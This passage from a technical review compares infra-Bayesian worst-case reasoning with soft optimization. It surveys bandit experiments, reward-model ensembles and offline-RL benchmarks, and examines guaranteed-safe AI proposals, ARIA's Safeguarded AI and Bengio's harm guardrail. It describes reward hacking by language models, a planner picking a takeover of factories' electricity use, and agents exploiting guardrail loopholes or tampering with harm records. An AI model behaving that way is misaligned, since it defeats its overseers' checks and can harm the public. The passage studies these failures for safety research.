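Aryal and colleagues built their agent for problems with a finite list of outcomes, in which one choice does not affect the situation the agent faces at the next. A credal set can contain infinitely many distributions, but the lowest expected value always occurs at one of its corners, so the agent stores only the corners. The infra-Bayesian update maps straight lines to straight lines and creates no new corners, so the number of stored corners does not grow as the agent learns.

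The agent averages over hypotheses that have probabilities and takes the worst case over the rest, as in Kosoy's theory. At each step it computes the lower expectation of every policy on a list, draws an action from the policy with the highest one, and updates on the result. To check the agent, the researchers gave it beliefs with no Knightian uncertainty in four bandit problems, and its choices matched a Bayesian agent's exactly.

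Their first test of Knightian uncertainty had two arms. Arm 1 gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and arm 2 did so with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. An unknown and possibly adversarial mechanism reset both probabilities each round. The infra-Bayesian agent always pulled arm 2 because its guaranteed expected reward was higher, 0.4 compared with 0.3. It would do so even after a long run in which arm 1 gave more reward, since the mechanism could reverse the pattern at any time. The agent's expected regret is at most 0.3 per round, which occurs when arm 2's probability is 0.4 and arm 1's is 0.7. An agent that always pulls arm 1 can have an expected regret of 0.5 per round.

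Each Bayesian agent in this comparison was certain of one corner of the allowed region, and some corners favour arm 1. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also have chosen arm 2. The infra-Bayesian agent's advantage was that it could act on the ranges alone, without a prior. The true probabilities always stayed within those ranges, so the experiment did not test cases where they fall outside the set.

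The researchers also tested the agent on Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor fills a box according to its forecast of the agent's choice. A transparent box held $1, and an opaque box held $10 only if the predictor expected the agent to leave the transparent one. If the predictor is right with probability α, taking only the opaque box earns 10α on average and taking both earns 11 − 10α. Taking only the opaque box is better when α exceeds 0.55, and the agent switched to doing so at that point. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so its model contained no error.

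### A trap behind the better arm

Their most informative experiment is a bandit with a hidden trap. One arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent is not told which is which. In a safe world, that is all the agent has to learn. In a risky world, each pull of the better arm also has a small chance of losing 1,000. The published regrets are consistent with a 1 per cent chance of that loss and runs of 100 pulls, which would make a pull of the trapped arm worth −9.3 on average.

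The infra-Bayesian agent assigned ordinary probabilities to which arm was better but none to whether the world was risky. The Bayesian agent started with probabilities for both and always pulled the arm with the highest expected reward.

| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
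| 99% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expecting 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The Bayesian agent did exactly as well as the infra-Bayesian one when its prior was correct, but when its prior was badly wrong, about two-thirds of its runs ended in catastrophe. Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws one hypothesis at random from its current beliefs and acts on it, barely reduced that rate, to 64.5 per cent.

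In mostly safe worlds, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, which corresponds to pulling the worse arm 99 times out of 100. The Bayesian agent lost about 15 points per run on average to catastrophes, so in these worlds caution lost more points than it saved.

The Bayesian agent failed in risky worlds because its prior was both wrong and confident. Once an agent knows which arm is better, it should avoid that arm if it thinks the chance of a risky world is above 4 per cent, because 0.7 − 10 × 0.04 equals 0.3. A Bayesian agent that started at 10 per cent would therefore usually have been cautious too, and would have lost a similar amount of reward in safe worlds. With a credal set, the designer does not have to choose this starting probability, which helps when there is no evidence for it.

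Both agents' hypotheses included the trap, so this experiment again concerns error inside the set. An infra-Bayesian agent whose set contained only safe worlds would have pulled the better arm almost every time, and in a risky world this would have carried about a 63 per cent chance of catastrophe.

A quantilizer needs a base distribution, which the experiment did not supply. Choosing between the arms at random would be a poor base distribution, since simply imitating it for 100 pulls in a risky world leads to catastrophe 39 per cent of the time. Suppose instead that experienced players pull the trapped arm only once in 100 times. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 that uses their play as its base distribution would pull that arm at most one time in ten, which limits the chance of catastrophe over 100 pulls to about 9.5 per cent. This limit holds even if the quantilizer does not account for the possibility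 of a trap.

### The worst score from several reward models

When developers train a language model against a reward model, the score keeps rising but the quality of the answers eventually falls, a failure known as overoptimization. One remedy is to train several reward models and give each answer the lowest of their scores. Another is to penalize KL divergence from the original language model.

Taking the lowest score is maximin over an action-by-action set, because the worst case for each answer can come from a different reward model. If at least one model does not overrate an answer, its lowest score is not too high. An answer that all the models overrate corresponds to an uncovered plan.

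Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) compared the two remedies in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters in place of human judgement, and trained ensembles of five much smaller reward models on the preference labels it produced. In some tests they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

The first experiments used best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 answers per question. Using the lowest of the five reward models' scores for each answer prevented overoptimization in these tests. It improved final quality over a single reward model by up to about 30 per cent, and by up to about 75 per cent when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Averaging the five scores worked about as well with clean labels, but with noisy labels quality eventually fell.

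Reinforcement learning moved the language model much further from its starting point. There, optimizing the lowest score reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a small KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, eliminating it required a KL penalty with a weight of 0.2, which noticeably reduced quality. Combining the two remedies worked better than using either alone because taking the worst case removed enough errors that a much looser limit on selection could handle the rest.

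The five reward models learned from the same data and differed only in their random starting values and the order of their training examples. Random label errors affect such models somewhat differently, so taking the worst case across the models can correct many of these errors. The overoptimization that remained under reinforcement learning suggests that the models also shared some errors.

### Errors that every reward model shares

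Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for such errors directly. They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then turned each into five reward models for each task. The 25 reward models for each size and task were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they disagreed about the answers a language model gave after being trained against one of them. They disagreed more when they were built on different language models, which made ensembles of those more useful. Summaries optimised against the average of five such reward models won 90 per cent of comparisons with the original model's summaries, compared with 87.3 per cent when all five shared one underlying language model and 85.3 per cent for a single reward model.

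Even the more varied ensembles left several kinds of reward hacking in place. About 8 per cent of the answers in the helpfulness data were lists, but this rose to roughly 50 per cent after training against the ensemble. Summaries doubled in length when the aim was quality, but became shorter and dropped numbers when the aim was factual accuracy, which left fewer claims to get wrong. All five members of the ensemble gave higher scores to these changes, so taking the minimum score could not correct the error.

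A limit on selection would not have stopped the lists either, unless it was very tight, because soft selection protects against errors in rare answers and lists were common from the start. If the original language model used lists 8 per cent of the time, a rise to 50 per cent multiplies their probability by only 6.25. A quantilizer with q = 0.16 allows that. The rise requires a KL divergence of at least about 0.6, while best-of-64 sampling can reach about 3.2.

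Eisenstein and colleagues attribute the agreement to how the models extrapolate. Ensembles are good at showing uncertainty about borderline cases, but far from the training data all the members may extend the same pattern, so they agree and are all wrong. The researchers also found that the KL penalty and the ensemble complement each other, since a good ensemble gave higher quality at the same distance from the original model.

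Their choice of judge affected how much reward hacking they measured. They measured less with a large reward model trained on the same preferences as the ensemble than with a separate language model that had not been trained on those preferences. This is a reason for caution about the results of Coste and colleagues, whose judge also supplied the training preferences. If that judge scored long answers higher than people would, the experiment would have counted longer answers as better.

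Eisenstein and colleagues found the minimum inferior overall to gentler ways of combining the scores, although the differences were small. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, explain this by applying Hansen and Sargent's penalty to the spread of scores for each answer. The resulting score is

−β log(average of exp(−r/β)),

where r runs over the scores of the different models. A very large β gives their average and a very small one gives their minimum. Suppose eight of ten models score an answer at 1 and the other two score it at 0. The average is 0.8 and the minimum is 0. With β = 0.5, the formula gives 0.59, so the two dissenting models lower the score without deciding it alone. The minimum ignores everything but the lowest score, which wastes information when the ensemble is small or its members are closely related.

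Another common rule subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues show that this rule matches their formula when the scores follow a normal distribution. In the example, with β = 0.05, it would give −0.8, which is lower than the score from any of the ten models.

Changing the formula that combines the models' scores does not correct errors that all the models share. If all ten models overrate an answer by 0.5, their average and minimum are both too high by 0.5, and so is any value between them.

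### Pessimism without disagreement

Some newer methods lower an answer's score for being unfamiliar, whether or not the reward models disagree about it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) trains a second network to predict features taken from a reward model, and uses that network's errors as a sign that an answer is unusual. In tests on school mathematics problems, best-of-N sampling with this penalty resisted reward hacking better than the alternatives. A version without the reward model's features generally did no better than the reward model alone.

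This approach can reduce errors outside the set if the overrated answers are also unusual. It would probably do little about the lists, because the reward models were trained on many of them.

Huang and colleagues use a χ² penalty, which needs only one reward model and guards against errors whose mean square stays within a limit. Their algorithm draws N answers and uses them to estimate a cut-off score. It then goes through the answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the cut-off. The penalty's strength is set separately from N, so a larger N makes the sampling more accurate without making the selection stricter.

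The χ² penalty also takes fewer samples to apply than a KL penalty. If the highest possible reward is ten times the penalty's weight, the χ² method needs on the order of 10 samples, ignoring logarithmic factors, while the KL version can need about 22,000. Huang and colleagues also report that a KL penalty can fail to match the χ² method's guarantee no matter how strong the penalty is.

In their experiments, the χ² method mattered most when the reward model was weak. The table shows the change in a small language model's accuracy on school mathematics, compared with giving a single answer:

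| Reward model | Size (parameters) | Best of 8,192 answers | χ² method |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| GEMMA-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| LLAMA-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| ARMO-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

With the weakest reward model, best-of-N lowered accuracy, while the χ² method roughly preserved it. With the two largest reward models, best-of-N was as good or slightly better. Many of the differences across the study were not statistically significant. The comparison favours the χ² method, because the researchers reported its results at the best penalty strength but kept N at 8,192 for best-of-N. They suspect that right-or-wrong scoring hides some of the χ² method's benefit, and that the gap could be wider if the test also checked the reasoning.

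These errors fall inside the set only if the average squared error is as small as the developer believes. A reward model that strongly overrates a common kind of answer has a large average error, and an accurate bound on that error would give a weak guarantee.

Other recent methods combine the two approaches. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) combines the lowest reward across an ensemble with a KL penalty in a single objective. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty from a reward model's compressed internal description of each answer. If the reward is a linear function of that description, applying the penalty is equivalent to maximizing the worst-case reward within a confidence set.

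### Is a wrong reward like a wrong world model?

For a single choice among complete plans, reward error can fairly stand in for world-model error, because a wrong prediction affects the choice only by changing the plan's estimated utility. The lists are reasonably analogous to the missing voltage variable, since in both cases all the models share the same error.

The comparison is weaker for long plans. Hahami and colleagues point out that the results of a language model's actions are known in advance, since adding a word changes the text exactly as expected. A world model has to predict what happens next, and its errors can accumulate over a plan. After the first serious error, the planner may be in a situation for which it has no data.

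One advantage of world models is that an operator can compare a forecast of the grid with what happened, whereas checking a reward model requires further human judgement. Operators may therefore find shared errors about the physical world sooner, provided the first error does not cause a disaster.

### Learned world models against recorded behaviour

Offline reinforcement learning tests errors in world models more directly. An agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and results, and cannot try anything new during training. *VIPO* (2025) describes two of the main approaches. Model-based methods learn to predict how the world responds to actions, then usually lower the reward where those predictions are uncertain. Other methods keep the new policy close to the behaviour in the record.

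*NeoRL-2* (Gao, Tu and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark designed to make such tests more realistic. Its seven tasks include industrial control, nuclear fusion and the treatment of patients. The data are limited and come from cautious controllers, actions can take effect after a delay, and outside factors disturb the results.

*Automatic Constraint Policy Optimization based on Continuous Constraint Interpolation Framework* (2026) gives scores on this benchmark for both approaches. In the table, TD3+BC is trained to get high rewards, with a penalty for departing from the recorded actions. MOBILE and RAMBO are pessimistic methods that use learned world models. MOBILE penalizes actions for which its models' predictions differ, and RAMBO trains its model to be unfavourable to the policy. All scores are on the same scale, and higher is better.

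| Task | Recorded behaviour | Imitation | TD3+BC | MOBILE | RAMBO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 69.3 | 68.6 | 82.0 | 65.5 | 24.1 |
| Simglucose | 73.9 | 75.1 | 74.2 | 9.3 | 10.8 |
| RocketRecovery | 75.3 | 72.8 | 79.7 | 43.7 | −44.2 |
| RandomFrictionHopper | 28.7 | 28.0 | 29.5 | 35.1 | 29.6 |
| DMSD | 56.6 | 65.1 | 60.0 | 64.4 | 76.2 |
| Fusion | 48.8 | 55.2 | 54.6 | 5.0 | 59.6 |
| SafetyHalfCheetah | 73.6 | 70.2 | 68.6 | 8.7 | −422.4 |
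| Total | 426.2 | 435.0 | 448.6 | 231.7 | −266.3 |

Staying close to the recorded behaviour improved on it modestly, while both pessimistic methods did much worse than it. One task accounts for most of RAMBO's deficit, but without that task RAMBO would still total only 156, compared with 380 for TD3+BC. RAMBO did clearly beat TD3+BC on two tasks, DMSD and Fusion.

These results suggest errors that the set of models did not cover. The models learned from the recorded behaviour, so they should be fairly accurate about it, and its lower expectation should be close to its true value. If the set also covered the true value of the policy that maximin chose, that policy should do at least about as well. If it does much worse, either the models overrated it or the search failed to find the policy with the highest lower expectation. We cannot tell which from the scores. Delays and outside disturbances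 are plausible sources of error shared by all the models, since a model that predicts the next moment from the current one alone would miss both.

Unequal tuning can distort these comparisons. Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025), in *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, note that many earlier studies tuned their methods using an unreported number of trials in the real task. The researchers instead gave each method a fixed range of settings and compared the methods after equal numbers of trials. On the datasets that did not involve locomotion, three pessimistic model-based methods, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO, ranked no higher than sixth out of ten and failed to beat imitation. The researchers partly blame settings that earlier work had fitted too closely to locomotion tasks.

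They then trained a policy on MOPO's learned world model, using a method that penalizes departures from the recorded behaviour. This combination did better than the other model-based methods on six of nine datasets and tied with MOPO on the other three. As with the reward models, limiting selection improved results that had remained poor under caution about the model.

Pessimistic world models do much better on some simpler tasks. *NeoRL* (2021), the predecessor of NeoRL-2, found model-based methods worse overall than methods without a world model. For NeoRL's locomotion tasks (simulated walking and running robots), *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) lists average scores of 28.5 for MOPO, 60.7 for MOBILE and 73.3 for VIPO, which penalizes inconsistent value estimates. CQL and EDAC, which have no world model, averaged 56.1 and 50.7.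 Both use pessimistic value estimates, so these figures do not compare pessimism with staying close to the recorded data. A Bayesian-inspired method that uses world models without explicit pessimism averaged 64.7, so a better model or training method can matter as much as the amount of caution.

MOBILE's performance depended heavily on the task. It beat both methods without world models on the locomotion tasks, but did worse than simple imitation on NeoRL-2. A developer who tested it only on the locomotion tasks would have had little warning that it would score 9.3 on Simglucose, where the recorded behaviour scored 73.9.

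ACPO, a method that adjusts its own limit, had the highest total on NeoRL-2 in the 2026 comparison, 512.2. It measures how probable the new policy's actions are under the recorded behaviour, tightens the limit when they become too improbable, and loosens it when it is stricter than necessary. The limit typically tightened early in training, when the value estimates were least reliable, and relaxed later. ACPO mainly limits selection, but it also makes a small worst-case calculation by using the lower of two value estimates.

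## What guaranteed-safe AI proposals choose

The best-known proposals for guaranteed-safe AI mostly rely on worst-case reasoning over world models, together with a checker that can reject a plan. None of them includes sampling from a trusted distribution to guard against errors in those models. Some limit how hard the planner optimizes in other ways, such as capping its score or switching to a simpler controller when the model seems wrong.

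### The open agency architecture

In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), David "davidad" Dalrymple proposed dividing a powerful AI system into parts that people can check separately. One part builds a scientific world model, another plans with it, and a third acts. The world model is infra-Bayesian, which here means that it predicts a credal set instead of a single distribution. Dalrymple left out a more ambitious branch of infra-Bayesian theory, which describes an agent as part of its own world, because he expected policies based on it to lack conservative safety properties.

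The planner is a reinforcement-learning system that looks for policies with high scores. During training, a simulator searches the set of models for ways the current policy could go wrong and shows them to the planner. Another program must then prove limits on how badly the finished policy can do under every model in the set. The planner therefore still maximizes a score, but a pessimistic one. The proposal uses a lottery only to settle on a compromise between people with different goals.

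*Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment* (Kolly and Segerie, 2023) explains that the scheme's sets are slightly more general than credal sets, because the probabilities in a distribution may add up to less than one. This allows for processes that never finish. If a set contains a distribution, it also contains every version of that distribution with lower probabilities. Including these versions doesn't change the highest probability of harm in the set, which is what a safety proof has to limit.

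In their account, language models supply a first draft of the policy and reinforcement learning improves it. Their limits apply to the agents' tasks. A narrow agent might have to stop after a minute and the high-level policy after a week, and several policies might have to agree before any of them acts. They do not describe a limit on how far training could move the policy from its first draft, which would be a form of soft optimization. The task limits can reduce the damage from a bad plan, but the planner can still choose the highest-scoring plan within those limits.

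The remaining danger is a harmful policy that looks safe under every model. One commenter on the 2022 post wrote that the set "hopefully contains something pretty close to reality", so that at least one model exposes any harmful policy. The commenter added that a system capable of finding the policy would also put adversarial pressure on the proof. The method helps with known possibilities that are hard to assign probabilities to, such as a stock market crash, but Kolly and Segerie acknowledge that it does not deal with facts nobody has thought of.

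### Capping the score

In 2023 davidad addressed over-optimization more directly, proposing to give the planner a limited task and a score that would be safe to maximize. If the score is the probability of success, a planner can nearly always raise it a little by gaining more power, so the score should stop rising at a reasonable level, such as 98 per cent.

Suppose an ordinary schedule has a guaranteed 98.5 per cent chance of meeting demand, and a plan to take control of factories' electricity use has a guaranteed 99.9 per cent chance. An ordinary maximizer picks the second plan. If scores are capped at 98 per cent, the two plans tie, and the planner has no reason to take over the factories' electricity use. But if the ordinary schedule guarantees only 96 per cent, the takeover scores two points more, so the planner picks it.

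To discourage such plans, davidad also proposed a penalty for moving the world away from the course it would have taken without powerful AI. A planner might then try to control people to keep the world on that course, so the models should allow for a very wide range of human behaviour. If people might react to interference in highly disruptive ways, a planner that judges plans by their worst case has reason to leave them alone. The proposal does not define how to measure departure from the original course. One critic asked how to define it, and how a planner could do anything useful when almost any action has side effects on people's lives.

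The cap would make maximin less likely to favour plans with false guarantees, because an uncovered plan could no longer outscore a sound plan that reaches 98 per cent. But the planner would still run whichever plan had the highest score after the penalty, and it would calculate the penalty with the same world model. If no model includes voltage, a schedule that shuts down most gas plants might appear to leave customers' lives unchanged. The planner could then choose that schedule every time, whereas a quantilizer's probability of choosing it would be limited.

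### Levels of world model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al.) ranks world models by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The last column below applies this scale to the grid.

| Level | World model | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay implicit in the training data | Nobody can inspect the assumptions |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | It may be wrong about schedules unlike those in its data |
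| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, which people can test against known scientific models | It may never generate a model that includes voltage |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts may overlook the same omission |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Data on the present condition of the lines may be wrong |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Hardly any useful schedule may pass |

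Even a perfect model of physics would leave gaps. Whether a molecule is toxic, for example, depends on facts about human cells that physical laws alone do not supply. A single system can also combine strong guarantees for its sensors with weaker models of people.

The framework can represent model uncertainty as a set of models, a distribution over models, or both. In the formal definition, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a set of distributions over what happens next. If the verifier takes the worst case separately for each action, the uncertainty is an action-by-action set, and a maximin planner gains nothing by randomizing.

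A modeller can instead couple the schedules by writing several world models, such as one for each power line that might be weak, and requiring the same model to apply to every schedule. The framework therefore allows but does not require the coupled sets that can make soft selection optimal.

Dalrymple and colleagues leave open how the AI produces its plans, provided that the verifier approves them, so the AI may be a maximizer. They require a specification that a plan can satisfy completely, which they say relieves the pressure to optimize. Once a plan meets the specification, the planner gains nothing by improving the plan further.

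How much this helps depends on how the planner chooses among the plans that pass. In the earlier example, 100 of the 100,000 schedules are uncovered, and each of those has a false guarantee of £12 million. If the specification requires a guaranteed saving of at least £9 million, about 20,000 covered schedules pass, along with the 100 uncovered ones. The framework permits a planner that picks at random from the base distribution until a schedule passes, which has about a 0.5 per cent chance of running an uncovered one. It also permits a planner that runs the passing schedule with the highest guarantee, which is certain to run an uncovered one.

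For errors outside the model, Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system while it runs. If observations conflict with the model, a backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. A self-driving car cannot switch off in traffic, so its backup would follow a shorter list of safety rules and make weaker assumptions about the road. Monitoring helps if it can detect the error before serious damage occurs. On the grid, the monitor would also have to measure voltage, because demand and generation could match the forecast until the blackout.

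### ARIA changes course

ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme aimed to turn these ideas into working tools. Its first director, davidad, wrote the 2024 version of its thesis, which describes a "gatekeeper" that checks what an autonomous AI is about to do. The world models were to include both probabilities and Knightian uncertainty, because some sets of possibilities have no natural probabilities. An AI would search for the worst way to resolve the unknowns.

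One example specification limits the probability that the AI harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing. This avoids one cause of paralysis. Suppose the models allow for a storm that blacks out the country whatever the AI does. In a plain worst case, every schedule has a 100 per cent chance of a blackout. If the verifier excludes blackouts that would have happened anyway, it might find a 0.3 per cent chance under the lean schedule and 0.01 per cent under the full one. For a grid, "doing nothing" would have to mean something like keeping the operators' own schedule, so the specification needs a reference policy even though the planner doesn't sample from it.

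The controller was to perform well in typical situations while meeting the safety limits. The suggested training methods include blocking actions that the verifier would reject and adding examples of failures to the training data. None of the suggested methods limits how far the controller moves from trusted behaviour. If verification failed, a separate backup policy with lower performance but stronger guarantees would take over. To keep modelling errors manageable, davidad looked for applications that scientists already understood well and whose behaviour was not too sensitive to small changes in starting conditions.

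The programme has since changed direction. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), davidad explained that ARIA had stopped selecting a team to build the specialised AI systems because general AI models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the same abilities anyway. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work into tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann adds that an international agreement to use gatekeepers had become less likely, so the programme now aims to make society more resilient.

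In 2026 davidad became a technical adviser after leading the programme for almost three years, and Ammann took over as director. ARIA (2026) reported the change in April. The programme is funding eight projects on cybersecurity, its first area of application. Its wider aims still include models with imprecise probabilities, and ARIA has supported Kosoy and Pathak's 2026 work on robust bandits. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

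Proofs suit cybersecurity better than the electricity grid, because programmers can define exactly what each instruction should do. According to ARIA's interview with davidad, a proof is also much harder for an AI to cheat than ordinary tests, because it has to cover every case. But attackers have broken into some formally verified systems by exploiting the physical behaviour of the hardware. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest extending the proofs down to the chips and sensors. Until then, an attacker can search for effects that the model leaves out, which a planner can also find by accident.

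Ammann's toolkit is meant to help people and AI systems write models and check proofs. It does not determine how hard an AI should search among the designs that pass those checks, so someone could use it with either a maximizer or a quantilizer.

### Has anyone shown that it works?

The roadmap that Kolly and Segerie published in 2023 began with small experiments, including an "infra-Bayesian Super Mario", followed by a model of a smart electricity grid. In a later review, one of the two wrote that this had not happened, and gave the lack of prototypes as the main reason for not recommending more such proposals to policymakers. Someone should have either built the game or reported that it was hard to build.

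A reader who had studied with Kosoy replied that neither of them could work out what an infra-Bayesian Super Mario would be. Another reader guessed that it meant testing the whole gatekeeper system inside a game, and later pointed to an ARIA funding call for such prototypes. A separate reviewer expected these prototypes to fail and thought that was a reason to try them early. The reviewer doubted that anyone could use the method to prove a robot factory safe, and thought a useful AI system would have to be able to handle at least about that much.

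The commenter on davidad's 2022 post had asked for a more specific demonstration: a toy problem in which every policy that passes optimizes in some new and milder way. The commenter reasoned that such a problem should exist if a set of models can rule out dangerous policies while leaving useful ones. According to the commenter, davidad agreed that this should be possible and had it on a list of things to demonstrate.

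Appel's ball theorem comes close to what the commenter wanted, but it requires a trusted distribution over plans, which the open agency architecture does not provide. Without one, there is no particular reason to expect a planner that uses a set of scientific models to optimize mildly.

The complaint about prototypes also has a partial answer. Aryal and colleagues built a working infra-Bayesian agent in 2026, and Kosoy and Pathak found efficient learning algorithms for one class of problems. Both results concern far simpler settings than a video game or a power grid. The agent chose from a list of policies the one with the highest lower expectation, so it did not demonstrate milder optimization. Even davidad once estimated only about a 30 per cent chance that the whole plan would work in time.

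### A limit on harm from cautious theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that checks each action just before an agent takes it. The guardrail holds many theories of the world and updates their probabilities by Bayes' rule. It blocks the action if the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory exceeds a threshold.

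To decide which theories are plausible, it ranks them from most to least probable. It keeps a theory if its probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. Suppose there are four theories about a proposed schedule:

| Theory | Probability given the data | Predicted chance of a blackout | Share of the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.1% | 100% |
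| 2 | 30% | 0.2% | 33% |
| 3 | 8% | 5% | 8.2% |
| 4 | 2% | 40% | 2% |

With α at 5 per cent, the guardrail keeps the first three theories and sets the limit at 5 per cent. With α at 1 per cent, it keeps all four and the limit rises to 40 per cent. The average prediction is 1.3 per cent. If the threshold is 2 per cent, a guardrail that uses the average allows the schedule, while the cautious one blocks it.

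Bengio and colleagues prove that the limit is correct for every action at every time, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

α < δ × the prior probability of the true theory.

The proof limits how far misleading data can lower the true theory's probability. The inverse of that probability does not rise on average as data arrive, so the chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is at most δ. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's probability never falls below δ times its prior. That bound is above α, so the guardrail keeps the true theory, and the highest harm predicted by any theory it keeps is at least as high as the true theory's prediction.

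If the true theory has a prior probability of 0.001 and δ is 5 per cent, α must be below 0.00005. If the true theory is missing, its prior probability is zero and no positive α works. The guarantee therefore depends on realizability, as it does for Cohen and Hutter's cautious agent.

A simpler version of the bound applies when the observations are independent and come from a fixed distribution. The guardrail then needs only the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm. After enough data, that theory predicts at least as much harm as the true one, although the theorem does not specify how much data is enough. If the true theory is not among those considered, probability concentrates on the theories whose predictions are closest to its own. On the grid, those theories might forecast ordinary days very well but fail to predict overvoltage.

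Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for bounds that need only partial explanations, so no theory has to describe the whole world correctly. Infra-Bayesian hypotheses serve the same purpose. But a partial theory would still have to be right about the harm in question.

The guardrail can also help prevent an agent from tampering with the record of harm. The data might indicate when harm occurs under one theory, but only when the system records harm under another. Both theories make the same predictions until the recording fails, so with a small enough α the guardrail is likely to keep both until then. If tampering counts as harm under the first theory, the guardrail can block it the first time an agent tries.

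### Testing the guardrail

The researchers tested the guardrail on a simulated slot machine with ten arms. Ten yes-or-no features described each arm, and a hidden list of ten yes-or-no weights determined its average payment. If a single payment was too high, the machine exploded and the game ended, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. The results covered 10,000 games of up to 25 pulls each.

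With α close to 1, the guardrail seldom blocked anything and explosions were common. With α close to 0, it blocked almost every action, so there were few explosions but little reward. For values in between, it performed much like a guardrail that used the average prediction, and sometimes did worse on both reward and explosions. Being cautious about theories did not clearly work better than averaging their predictions, even though the true theory was always among the hypotheses.

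There were 1,024 possible lists of weights, all equally likely at the start, so the guarantee required an α below about 0.00005 for 95 per cent confidence in the limit. An α that small would presumably make the guardrail block nearly everything. Even a guardrail given the true probabilities had many explosions when its threshold allowed a 10 per cent risk per pull, since that compounds to a 93 per cent risk over 25 pulls.

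The agent behind the guardrail chose arms at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(expected reward/2), rather than maximizing expected reward. This is KL regularization with a uniform base distribution over the ten arms. The researchers did not present this sampling rule as a safeguard or compare it with a maximizer, so the experiment does not show how much the rule contributed to safety.

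A more capable agent might look for actions that the guardrail wrongly accepts. Bengio and colleagues list as an open problem how to ensure that an agent has not learned to exploit loopholes in the risk estimates. Soft selection would help if the loopholes were rare. If trusted operators propose the actions and the guardrail accepts 80 per cent of them, no action becomes more than 1.25 times as likely as it was among the proposals. There is no such limit when an agent searches for the highest-scoring acceptable action.

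Bengio's 2025 Scientist AI proposal goes further by doing without an agent. The system develops theories to explain observations and answers questions about them with probabilities, but it is meant to have no goals of its own. It accounts for model uncertainty through the probabilities it assigns to the theories. This design removes one source of pressure on the estimates, but people still decide what to do with the answers. The grid operators become the maximizer if they ask for the expected saving from a million schedules and run the one with the highest estimate. If they use the system as a guardrail for another AI, that AI may be a maximizer.
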